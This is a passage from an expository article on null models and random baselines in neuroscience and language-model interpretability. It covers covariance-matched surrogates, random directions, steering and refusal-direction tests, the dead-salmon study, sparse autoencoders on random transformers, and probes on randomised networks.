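S_C(c, c′) = Σ x(t, n, c) x(t, n, c′), summed over times and neurons

S_T describes how smoothly activity changes, S_N describes which neurons vary together, and S_C describes which conditions evoke similar responses. The surrogates keep the means and these three matrices. An analyst can also keep only one or two of the matrices to see which ones a pattern depends on.

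Some results can never distinguish a recording from such surrogates. PCA uses only S_N, so its components explain about as much variance in the surrogates as in the recording. Phantom oscillations come from the similarity between moments, which S_T measures, so they appear in the surrogates too.

### Two ways of making them

Corrected Fisher randomisation starts with an ordinary shuffle, which destroys the covariances. It then applies a matrix of weights to the shuffled data and adjusts the weights until the covariances are as close as possible to the original ones. This takes relatively little compute, and the surrogates are made of real responses. But the match is only approximate, and the real responses may carry over more features than intended, which would make the test too strict.

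The other method, tensor maximum entropy, generates new numbers. Of all the probability distributions with the required means and covariances, it uses the one with the most entropy, which assumes the least about everything else. Constraints of this kind lead to a Gaussian distribution. If we describe the block by the eigenvectors of the three matrices, the entry for time pattern i, neuron pattern j and condition pattern k is an independent random number with variance

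v_ijk = 1/(a_i + b_j + c_k)

where the constants a, b and c make the variances add up to the eigenvalues of S_T, S_N and S_C.

A small example shows what this keeps and scrambles. It has two time patterns (an early and a late burst), two groups of neurons, and two contrasts between reaches (left against right, near against far). In the recording, the early burst occurs only in group one and differs only between left and right, with a variance of 3. The late burst occurs only in group two and differs only between near and far, with a variance of 1. Each of the three matrices then has eigenvalues 3 and 1.

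The recording contains two of the eight possible combinations of a burst, a group and a contrast. Solving for the constants shows that these two have variances of 1.98 and 0.15 in the surrogates, or 53% of the total. The other 47% is in the six combinations that never occurred. The surrogates therefore match the recording in its bursts, groups and contrasts, and in the amount of each, but not in how they are combined. This means the test can detect a pattern that depends on how they are combined.

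Maximum entropy surrogates match the covariances exactly, but only on average over many draws, and they take more computation. They are also Gaussian, whereas firing rates are not, since they cannot fall below zero, for example. A statistic sensitive to this difference could score higher on the recorded data than on the surrogates for reasons unrelated to the claim.

### Prefrontal and motor cortex

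Elsayed and Cunningham applied their control to two kinds of published result. One came from demixed PCA, the variant that separates the effects of different task variables. Kobak and colleagues developed its current form because neurons in prefrontal cortex tend to respond to several variables at once. Their vibration task had twelve conditions, combining six frequencies of the earlier vibration with two possible decisions. Six ordinary principal components explained 69% of the variance but mixed the two variables. An alternative method, which weights neurons by how strongly they depend on each variable, gave two components that explained only 22% of the variance and still mixed the variables.

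Demixed PCA begins by averaging. It splits the data **X** into a part that depends only on time, parts that vary with the stimulus, the decision or the combination of both, and noise. For each part **X**_φ except the noise, it then minimises

‖**X**_φ − **F**_φ **D**_φ **X**‖²

The decoder **D**_φ reduces the full activity to a few values, and the encoder **F**_φ rebuilds the averages from them. Ordinary PCA rebuilds **X** itself and uses the same directions for both steps. Demixed PCA can read a variable out along one direction and rebuild it along another, and its components for different variables need not be at right angles.

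A method that searches for the weights that best reproduce a stimulus will often find good ones, so it needs a strict control. When Elsayed and Cunningham ran demixed PCA on prefrontal recordings and on their surrogates, the decision readout was better than expected from the surrogates, but the stimulus readout was not.

The other result was that a single linear rule predicts how activity in motor cortex changes during a reach. One of the datasets had 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. The rule fitted the recordings better than it fitted any type of surrogate, including those that matched all three covariance matrices. The surrogates also showed some rotation, so the covariances account for part of the pattern.

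This result is evidence against the claim that smoothness and correlation fully explain the rotations, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind them. In the tuning model that Michaels and colleagues built, each neuron follows the movement with its own fixed delay. These delays link times to neurons, and the surrogates break that link, so the model might well pass the test without any internal dynamics.

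Other groups have adopted the method. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* fits a recurrent network model to the activity that follows the end of a sound. The model fit the recordings significantly better than it fit maximum entropy surrogates, which suggests that it captures something about how the neurons act together.

### An expected pattern may still be real

Elsayed and Cunningham stress that a pattern that fails the test is still real, but is expected from simpler features of the data. The monkeys had to remember a frequency for three seconds, and prefrontal cortex may have helped them do so even though the stimulus readout failed the test. The covariance S_C records how similar the responses to different frequencies are, which is part of the brain's information about the stimulus. The failure means only that those similarities and the other covariances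 already imply the readout.

The result also depends on which facts the researcher treats as basic. If one group of neurons excites another while suppressing itself, the circuit oscillates, and the oscillation produces correlations between neurons. Surrogates that keep these correlations therefore include some of the circuit's effects in the null model. They should keep the correlations if the researcher takes them for granted, but not if the researcher wants to explain them, and which of these applies can't be determined from the data.

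### Random directions in language models

Researchers who study language models have begun to use similar controls, mostly to judge single directions. They usually compare a direction with isotropic ones, which are equally likely to point anywhere. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an isotropic direction has on average 0.13% of its squared length along any given principal component, even one that holds 10% of the variance. It lies mostly along dimensions in which real activations hardly vary, and may have little effect on the model.

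In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction generally changed the model's predictions about as much as moving it in a random direction based on the covariance of real activations, although the result varied by layer. They obtained each direction by drawing two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and taking the difference between them. Earlier work had instead compared the reconstructions with isotropic moves of the same distance, which changed the predictions far less. That comparison had made the reconstruction errors seem pathological, as if the autoencoders were losing exactly what the model needed.

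Every group of autoencoder directions tested affected the output more than isotropic random directions did. Against matched random directions, the result depended on the type of autoencoder and how many entries it used per token, and some groups affected the output less than the matched directions did. Differences between two real activations had nearly the same effect as matched random directions, so on this measure the covariance accounted for most of what distinguishes real activations from isotropic noise.

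### Controls that keep too little or too much

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested one direction against several nulls. They took 128 pairs of contrasting examples and averaged the differences between their activations in Qwen3-14B, an open model. Adding the resulting direction made the model less sycophantic, shifting the score between two possible answers by 4.23 points. They then tried 320 directions of each of three kinds, scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

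| Comparison directions | What they keep | 95th percentile of effect | Number above 4.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Nothing but scale | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | The main subspace of the activations | 3.84 | 0 |
| Average of the same differences, each with a random sign | The examples and the way of combining them | 4.12 | 4 |

Luo and colleagues had set a 1% significance threshold in advance. The direction met it when compared with isotropic and principal-component directions, but not when compared with sign-randomised ones. It looked less unusual against null directions that preserved more of the data's structure.

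But the sign-randomised directions kept some of the concept too. A quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8. Luo and colleagues explain that randomising the signs still leaves a component along the real direction. Let **d**_i be the difference for pair i, n the number of pairs and **u** the real direction scaled to length one. The component along **u** has a typical size of rms(**d**_i·**u**)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs, and the whole randomised vector has a length of about rms(‖**d**_i‖)/√n. The typical cosine is the ratio of the two, and √n cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't lower it. The formula gives 0.61, and the measured value was 0.58. The randomisation test can still be valid, but many of the directions it compares with the real one are near copies of it.

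Other null models preserve too little of the data's structure. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tests whether a classifier trained on some conditions also works on others. Its null model permutes the units separately in each of eight conditions, which preserves the values within each condition but destroys all similarity between conditions. Conditions that merely shared a topic or a format could therefore score above this null, much as correlated neurons score above a shuffle.

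### When one unit dominates the covariance

Matching the covariance can also fail. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes such failures in a study of how models represent refusal and morality. The test measures how much of a direction, such as the one for refusal, lies within a small subspace built from moral concepts, and compares the result with those for random directions drawn from the covariance of the activations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) sets the pass mark at the 95th percentile of the random directions' values plus 0.05.

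In many language models, a few units have enormous values. A single unit accounts for 59% of the activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions matched to this covariance nearly all point almost the same way as the dominant unit, and therefore as one another. For Qwen, the 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between them was 0.995, so no real pair of directions could be noticeably more alike. In OLMo-3, where the largest unit accounts for 1.4% of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

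The main remedy is to divide each unit by its standard deviation before computing the covariance, and another is to remove every unit that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. The two remedies led to opposite conclusions on one question about refusal. Refusal scored 0.20 against 0.10 for the control directions after standardisation, but 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55 after removal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no repair of the null can resolve such a case and that the measurement has to be made at another token or with another prompt format.

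A different failure occurred in OLMo-3 at the last token before the model's reply. Moral directions left out when building the moral subspace scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557), so directions that plainly belonged in the subspace would have failed the test. Activations at this token effectively vary in only about 15 dimensions, so a three-dimensional subspace catches around √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of a random direction's length. A low score for refusal at this token therefore cannot show whether refusal and morality are related. Reblitz-Richardson found this problem only because the study included a positive control, a case where the answer was known to be yes.

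### Fitting the method to matched data

These studies compare a direction with random directions. Elsayed and Cunningham go further by rerunning the whole method on surrogate data. No published study appears to have done this for a sparse autoencoder or a concept probe, using surrogate activations with the same covariance as the real ones, so the tests described below are proposals.

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) applied sparse coding, the forerunner of sparse autoencoders, to the vectors that language models assign to tokens. A score that combines sparsity and reconstruction error was much better for these vectors than for Gaussian noise. But the noise had equal variance in every direction. If most of the variance of real vectors lies in a limited number of directions, fewer dictionary entries can reconstruct them, whether or not the model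 has sparse features. Comparing the real vectors with noise that has the same covariance would show how much of the advantage remains.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) fits a method to matched data, though the method doesn't look for features. The paper describes what a layer adds to the residual stream in two ways: by the linear rule that best predicts the addition, and by the layer's average local slope. The two are provably identical if the inputs are Gaussian. Their cosine similarity was 0.98 on synthetic activations with the real mean and covariance but only 0.44 on real activations, so real activations have structure beyond their mean and covariance.

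That structure need not consist of features, however, because heavy tails or clusters of similar tokens would also separate real activations from Gaussian ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds richer surrogates by combining autoencoder directions in realistic proportions. Real activations have a plateau around them, a range of small changes that hardly affect the output, but even these richer surrogates lacked one.

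For a sparse autoencoder, the test would be to train two copies with the same dictionary size and sparsity, one on real activations and the other on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. Gaussian data have no sparse directions to find, so any variance the second copy explains is due to the covariance. One dominant direction could make both copies score very well, so it would be better to measure reconstruction outside the leading principal component, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the data, which addresses a different concern.

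### Testing a direction for past tense

Suppose a researcher claims that Gemma-2-2B has a direction for the past tense. Token positions, units and prompts then take the place of times, neurons and conditions. Each position has to mean the same thing in every prompt, as time bins do across reaches, so each prompt could end with the same eight tokens. With 100 sentences in both past and present tense, the data have 200 prompts, 8 positions and 2,304 units, or about 3.7 million numbers. A full covariance matrix would have nearly seven trillion distinct entries, but the maximum entropy method needs only 200 + 8 + 2,304 = 2,512 constants.

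The obvious statistic is how far apart the two tenses are, and it cannot pass. Let y_p be 1/100 for past-tense prompts and −1/100 for the others. The squared distance between the two averages, over all positions and units, is

Σ y_p y_q S_P(p, q), summed over all pairs of prompts

where S_P is the covariance matrix across prompts. The surrogates keep S_P, so they keep the distance as well. The same goes for the accuracy of most linear probes that read all positions at once, because their predictions depend only on the dot products between prompts, which are the entries of S_P.

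The researcher could drop the effect of tense from S_P and keep only similarities due to topic, length and style. A probe would then easily outperform the surrogates, but this would show only that the activations contain some information about tense, which hardly anyone doubts, since the prompts contain different words.

A more useful claim is that the same direction marks the past tense at all eight positions. Subtracting the average present-tense activation from the average past-tense activation at each position gives eight differences, which form the rows of a matrix **D**. The statistic is the largest share of the rows' total squared length that lies along any single direction. It is 100% if the eight differences are parallel and 12.5% if they are equally long and at right angles to each other.

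A share of 85% is not by itself strong evidence for a common direction, because activations at neighbouring tokens resemble each other in general. If the correlation between any two of the eight positions is 0.8, the leading eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.6, out of a total of 8. A difference between prompts that had nothing to do with tense would then have a share of about 83%. Comparison with the surrogates, which have the same similarity between positions, would show whether 85% is unusual.

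The number of surrogates limits how small the P value can be. If none of B surrogates beats the real data, P is 1/(B + 1), and correcting for three separate tests can triple it. Luo and colleagues began with 100 random directions of each kind and realised that even a perfect result would give a corrected P value of 0.03. With 320, it gave 0.009.

Before running the test, the researcher should standardise the units so that none dominates the covariance. The test also needs a positive control. The researcher could scramble which sentence of each pair counts as past tense, add a fixed direction to the activations of the prompts now labelled "past" at all eight positions, and check that the test detects that direction. Repeating this with weaker and weaker additions would show how strong a common direction has to be for the test to detect it.

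## Would a network that has learned nothing show the same features?

Researchers use surrogate data to check whether chosen statistics of a recording are enough to produce a pattern. A cruder control is to run the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain what they are looking for. If the analysis still finds it, something else must have produced the result. The best-known example of this control is a brain scan of a dead fish.

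### A salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned one dead salmon with functional MRI, which infers brain activity from blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations for ten seconds at a time, with twelve seconds of rest in between, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling.

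They tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest, at a threshold of P < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone should produce about eight (8,064 × 0.001). Standard processing blurs neighbouring voxels together, so false positives tend to clump and a minimum cluster size gives little protection against them. After correction for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

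The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For an overall threshold of 0.05, each voxel would need a P value below 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods. One limits the chance of any false positive, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the findings.

The study criticized the failure to correct for multiple comparisons, not brain imaging itself. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted 193 of 260 articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 (74%) that did make the correction. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Craig Bennett wanted to persuade the minority who didn't, but some bloggers concluded that the fish was still thinking. The reported test only compared photographs with rest, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is wrong to say that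 the salmon's voxels distinguished emotions.

Correcting for multiple comparisons leaves other errors in place. If researchers pick the voxels that correlate best with some measure and then report that correlation from the same data, it will be too high, even if every voxel passed a corrected test. Bennett and colleagues list this as a separate problem, along with slow drift in the signal and the similarity of successive scans.

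A dead salmon is a limited control because its signals are unrelated to the photographs, so it shows only what an analysis finds in noise. A stricter control would be a working brain that receives the same images through the same kinds of cells but has random connections. Neuroscientists can't make one, but an AI researcher can replace a model's weights with random numbers and rerun the analysis on the same text.

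### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token.

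| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, as above | Random, but the same whenever a token recurs |
| Step 0 | The random values from which training began | Random, but the same whenever a token recurs |
| Noise control | Learned | Fresh random numbers at every occurrence |

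To score the autoencoders, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each and had Llama-3.1-70B write a description of the text that activated each feature. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it judge, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means the descriptions always let the model tell correct marks from incorrect ones.

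For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and variance explained was broadly similar. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. The noise control is the closest equivalent of the dead salmon because its activations have no stable relation to the text, and its scores stayed near chance, as they should. The randomised models received misleadingly high scores because their activations do depend on the text.

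The features themselves differed. One feature from a step-0 model responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical practice equipment and running shoes. A language model can describe such a feature easily, because it depends on a single word and ignores the meaning. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p_v is the share that falls on token v, the entropy is

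H = −Σ p_v log p_v

A feature's token entropy is zero if it responds to only one token and 2.08 if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and good descriptions, as one would expect of an abstract concept that many words can express. In the randomised models, features that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

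The average score hides this difference, so much of the problem may lie in the scoring. A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* said that interpretability researchers had responded similarly, accepting the results but attributing them partly to the automated descriptions. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that far fewer features reappeared in a second autoencoder when GPT-2 had random weights, although automated descriptions could still score well.

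### How structure gets through random weights

Text has structure before any model processes it. Most words are rare, and each tends to appear in text about particular subjects, so a feature that detects one word looks meaningful. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a token's embedding is still part of the sum at later layers. Layers with random weights add arbitrary vectors to that sum, but much of the information about which token it was can remain.

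Heap and colleagues show with a simple model that multiplication by random weights need not destroy sparse structure. Suppose an input **x** is a sum of a few directions, **x** = **Dz**, where the columns of **D** are the directions and most entries of **z** are zero. A layer with weights **W** turns it into

**Wx** = (**WD**)**z**

An input made of twice direction 4 plus three times direction 9 becomes twice the new direction 4 plus three times the new direction 9. The directions change, but the coefficients stay the same, so they are just as sparse. An autoencoder trained on the output could find the new directions, and these could have the same descriptions as the old ones.

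Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one hidden layer. The data combined three sparse sources in two dimensions, which made the points lie along a few arms. The output kept these arms and had fewer points between them. In a larger test, autoencoders could represent sparse inputs with far fewer active entries than they needed for Gaussian noise, but the difference was small after both had passed through a random network. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. It is still unclear which effect matters more in language models.

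In chess, by contrast, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, according to earlier work that Heap and colleagues cite. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the way that useful words are. If so, a random network can seem to have learned a concept only when that concept is already easy to pick out of its input.

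### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. On their synthetic data, most types of autoencoder had explained much of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the true directions. Differences in how often those directions occur help explain this. The most common occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in 3 per million. With frequencies spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can cover most of the data with those and approximate the rest.

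The exception was TopK, which fixes the number of active entries for each activation. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to this stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The other three were BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch of activations; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature; and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. TopK also did best on a second synthetic test with correlated features, but on a real language model it had no comparable advantage over its own randomised versions.

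In their test on a real model, Korznikov and colleagues trained three partly random autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder's decoder is its dictionary of directions, and its encoder computes how active each direction is. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training while the encoder learns. The *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can change as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

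They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on variance explained, the quality of automated descriptions, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the feature that best distinguishes, say, French text from other languages, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that feature. Causal editing copies selected feature values from one subject to another. After a good edit from Tokyo to Paris, the model's output will place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

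These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features per token, averaged over three training runs:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

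The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained autoencoders on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The table shows that these figures come from different baselines and that no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

In the summary, the baselines score 0.87 on automated descriptions and the trained autoencoder scores 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Still, both the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder had some features with descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

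An edit that changed nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The random versions came close to those scores, but this is weak evidence of anything because the trained versions had hardly any success.

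Across all the models and layers, the trained autoencoder did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training helps, but the margins are small enough that a good score on one of these measures isn't proof that the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

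### Which part is random?

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If a direction **d** has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point **r**, then

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

where **u** is a direction at right angles to **r**, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose **u** freely. If **u** is the direction of a real feature, the autoencoder's direction will have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would only reach about 0.1.

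Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying close to one of these directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation correctly rules out a close match, but it doesn't rule out a direction with a similarity of 0.6, which can still serve much of the same function as the feature.

Their own tests with tighter limits help show how much the movement matters. The top row here is the fully frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly, as in the soft-frozen versions. The frozen decoder in the previous table explained more variance because its random directions followed the covariance of real activations.

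| Minimum similarity to start | Largest free part | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing change between minimum similarities of 0.80 and 0.95. The comparison with the fully frozen decoder is more revealing. A minimum of 0.95 lets each direction turn by at most 18 degrees, but that is enough to raise variance explained from 43% to 69% and editing from 0.56 to 0.68. The objection is therefore right about those two measures, where much of the soft-frozen decoder's success comes from what it learned. It doesn't explain the probing scores, since the fully frozen decoder does at least as well.

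The encoder, which is free to learn in both decoder baselines, could also explain the probing scores. It determines how active each feature is, and both probes and the language models that write feature descriptions use those activations. A frozen decoder with good probing scores is thus a learned detector attached to a random direction. The fairest control for probing and descriptions is the frozen encoder, whose scores drop more on both. Editing writes directions back into the model, so the fully frozen decoder is the more relevant control there, and edits made with it have little effect.

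Even the frozen encoder works on the activations of a trained Gemma, so it isn't a control for a network that has learned nothing. If Gemma places French text in one region of activation space, some of 73,728 random directions will point roughly towards that region. A feature with one of those directions will also detect French in new text, so neither fresh data nor a correction for multiple comparisons would show that the match arose by chance. Randomising both the model and the encoder would show how much of the 0.64 comes from Gemma's training.

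### Benchmarks that can't tell good from bad

When a random baseline scores about as well as a trained autoencoder, either the two are about equally good or the test is too imprecise to separate them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this imprecision by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For a difference between two scores from single runs to be reliable, it must be at least 0.035 for one-feature probing, 0.016 for automated descriptions, and 0.004 for the editing score.

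The 0.03 gap on probing between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is thus about the size that a change of seed can produce. Averaging over three runs makes smaller gaps detectable, but the trained autoencoders' scores also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.026. The soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder trail the trained autoencoder by 0.06 and 0.08, gaps that are harder to attribute to noise. A newer version of the probing test would be better for repeating the comparison, because it uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and has a threshold of only 0.004.

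Chanin also ran the opposite control, a perfect autoencoder built with the true directions and correct activations for synthetic data with 16,384 known features. On one common benchmark, which measures how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association from a classifier, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. On another, scores for real autoencoders fell during training. Probing did better, and its scores generally rose with the quality of the autoencoder. But when the probe could use 16 features, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single true features, although the autoencoders' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

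The trained autoencoders in that range included BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, the types that did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data. Chanin's measure leaves out most of the rare features, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that poor recovery depends on the data and training settings as well as the type of autoencoder.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing new autoencoder designs with all three baselines by training them on the same data, running the same tests and comparing the scores one measure at a time. Some later work includes such a control. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, uses five autoencoders with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones.

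### Probes on random networks

Probes have the same problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers replaced all the weights in BERT, an early Google language model, with random numbers. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive (P < 0.05), and a probe predicted it better than chance.

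These two results have different causes. The researchers had tested many components in many layers without correcting for the number of tests, as in the salmon study, and they expect the weak correlations to disappear after correction. The probe's success can be a real effect, but it doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a random network gives "terrible" the same embedding every time, so the average activation carries some information about sentiment. Correction can't remove a real effect, and more data would only make it more significant.

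The paper sorts such failures into four kinds:

- *Estimation error.* The result varies with the sample, the seed or the number of tests. Corrections and error bars deal with this.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a straight direction and the model uses a curve.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
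- *Mismatch between measurement and claim.* The researcher measures whether a probe can read a property and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT example combines the first and last kinds. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and neither a correction nor a comparison with a random network solves it. Even when a trained model easily outperforms every random network, two different accounts of how the trained model works can fit equally well.

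Random networks do help with the last kind. Many versions take little compute to create, and the right one depends on what the researcher wants to rule out.

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and the text | The activations carry information about the property |
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Training added to what the words already provide |
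| Layers random, embeddings learned | What the model knows about single tokens | Later layers added something |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | That block contributes |
| Partly trained network | The architecture and early learning | The property developed later in training |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Individual units matter |

A poorly chosen control makes the test uninformative. Suppose **Q** is a rotation, **h** an activation and **w** the weights of a linear probe. Then (**Qw**)·(**Qh**) = **w**·**h**, so the probe **Qw** makes the same predictions from the rotated activations as **w** makes from the originals. A linear probe therefore cannot do better on a layer than on a rotated copy of it, however much the network has learned. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single units, because it mixes their activations.

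Another approach keeps the trained network and changes the task. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on them as on real grammatical categories, its accuracy on the categories may reflect its capacity to memorise. A random network instead helps check whether the information was already in the input.

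*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat chance by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although later layers showed a trend in that direction. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because knowing the word is often enough to know its part of speech, so a probe can do well even on a random network.

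The third test used the place names that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected, this time with Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38% at the last layer. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the embeddings, and by the last layer the difference from the random layers was far too large to be chance. The model therefore adds some information about location as it processes a name, but most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings were themselves trained, measuring how a network that had learned nothing would score would require randomising them too.

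## Does the component come back in another animal or another training run?

A component that describes a brain or a model, rather than a single recording or training run, should reappear when researchers repeat the analysis. Whether it does depends on what they compare, because two analyses can yield the same plane in activity space but none of the same directions within it.

### Same plane, different axes

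Suppose two sources drive three neurons. Source 1 excites neurons A and C, and source 2 excites B and C. Let **Z** be a table of the sources' values, with a row for each time bin, and **W** a table of their weights, with a row for each source. The neurons' activity is then **ZW**. For any rotation **R**, the product **RR**ᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so

**ZW** = (**ZR**)(**R**ᵀ**W**)

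The rotated values and weights therefore produce the same activity as the originals. In this example, **R** has 0.6 and −0.8 in its top row and 0.8 and 0.6 in its bottom row, which is a turn of 53 degrees:

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Component values in bin 1 | 5, 0 | 3, −4 |
| Component values in bin 2 | 0, 5 | 4, 3 |
| Weights of component 1 on A, B, C | 1, 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 |
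| Weights of component 2 on A, B, C | 0, 1, 1 | −0.8, 0.6, −0.2 |
| Activity of A, B, C in bin 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 5 |
| Activity of A, B, C in bin 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 5, 5 |

The data determine the plane that contains the activity, but choosing the axes within that plane requires a further assumption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and lists it among its failure types.

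PCA keeps its components at right angles and orders them by variance, which gives a unique answer unless two components have equal variance, as the sine and cosine components of the months do. PCA can then place the axes of the circle at any angle.

The rotated axes in the table produce a value of −4, so requiring values to be non-negative rules them out. The requirement works here because each source is sometimes active alone. If the sources' values had been (4, 3) and (3, 4), a small rotation in either direction would have kept every value positive.

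Choosing the sparsest axes also gives the right result in the table, where the absolute values sum to 10 for the original axes and 14 for the rotated ones. But it gives the wrong result for the overlapping values (4, 3) and (3, 4). These true values sum to 14, while turning the axes by 37 degrees gives (5, 0) and (4.8, 1.4), which sum to 11.2.

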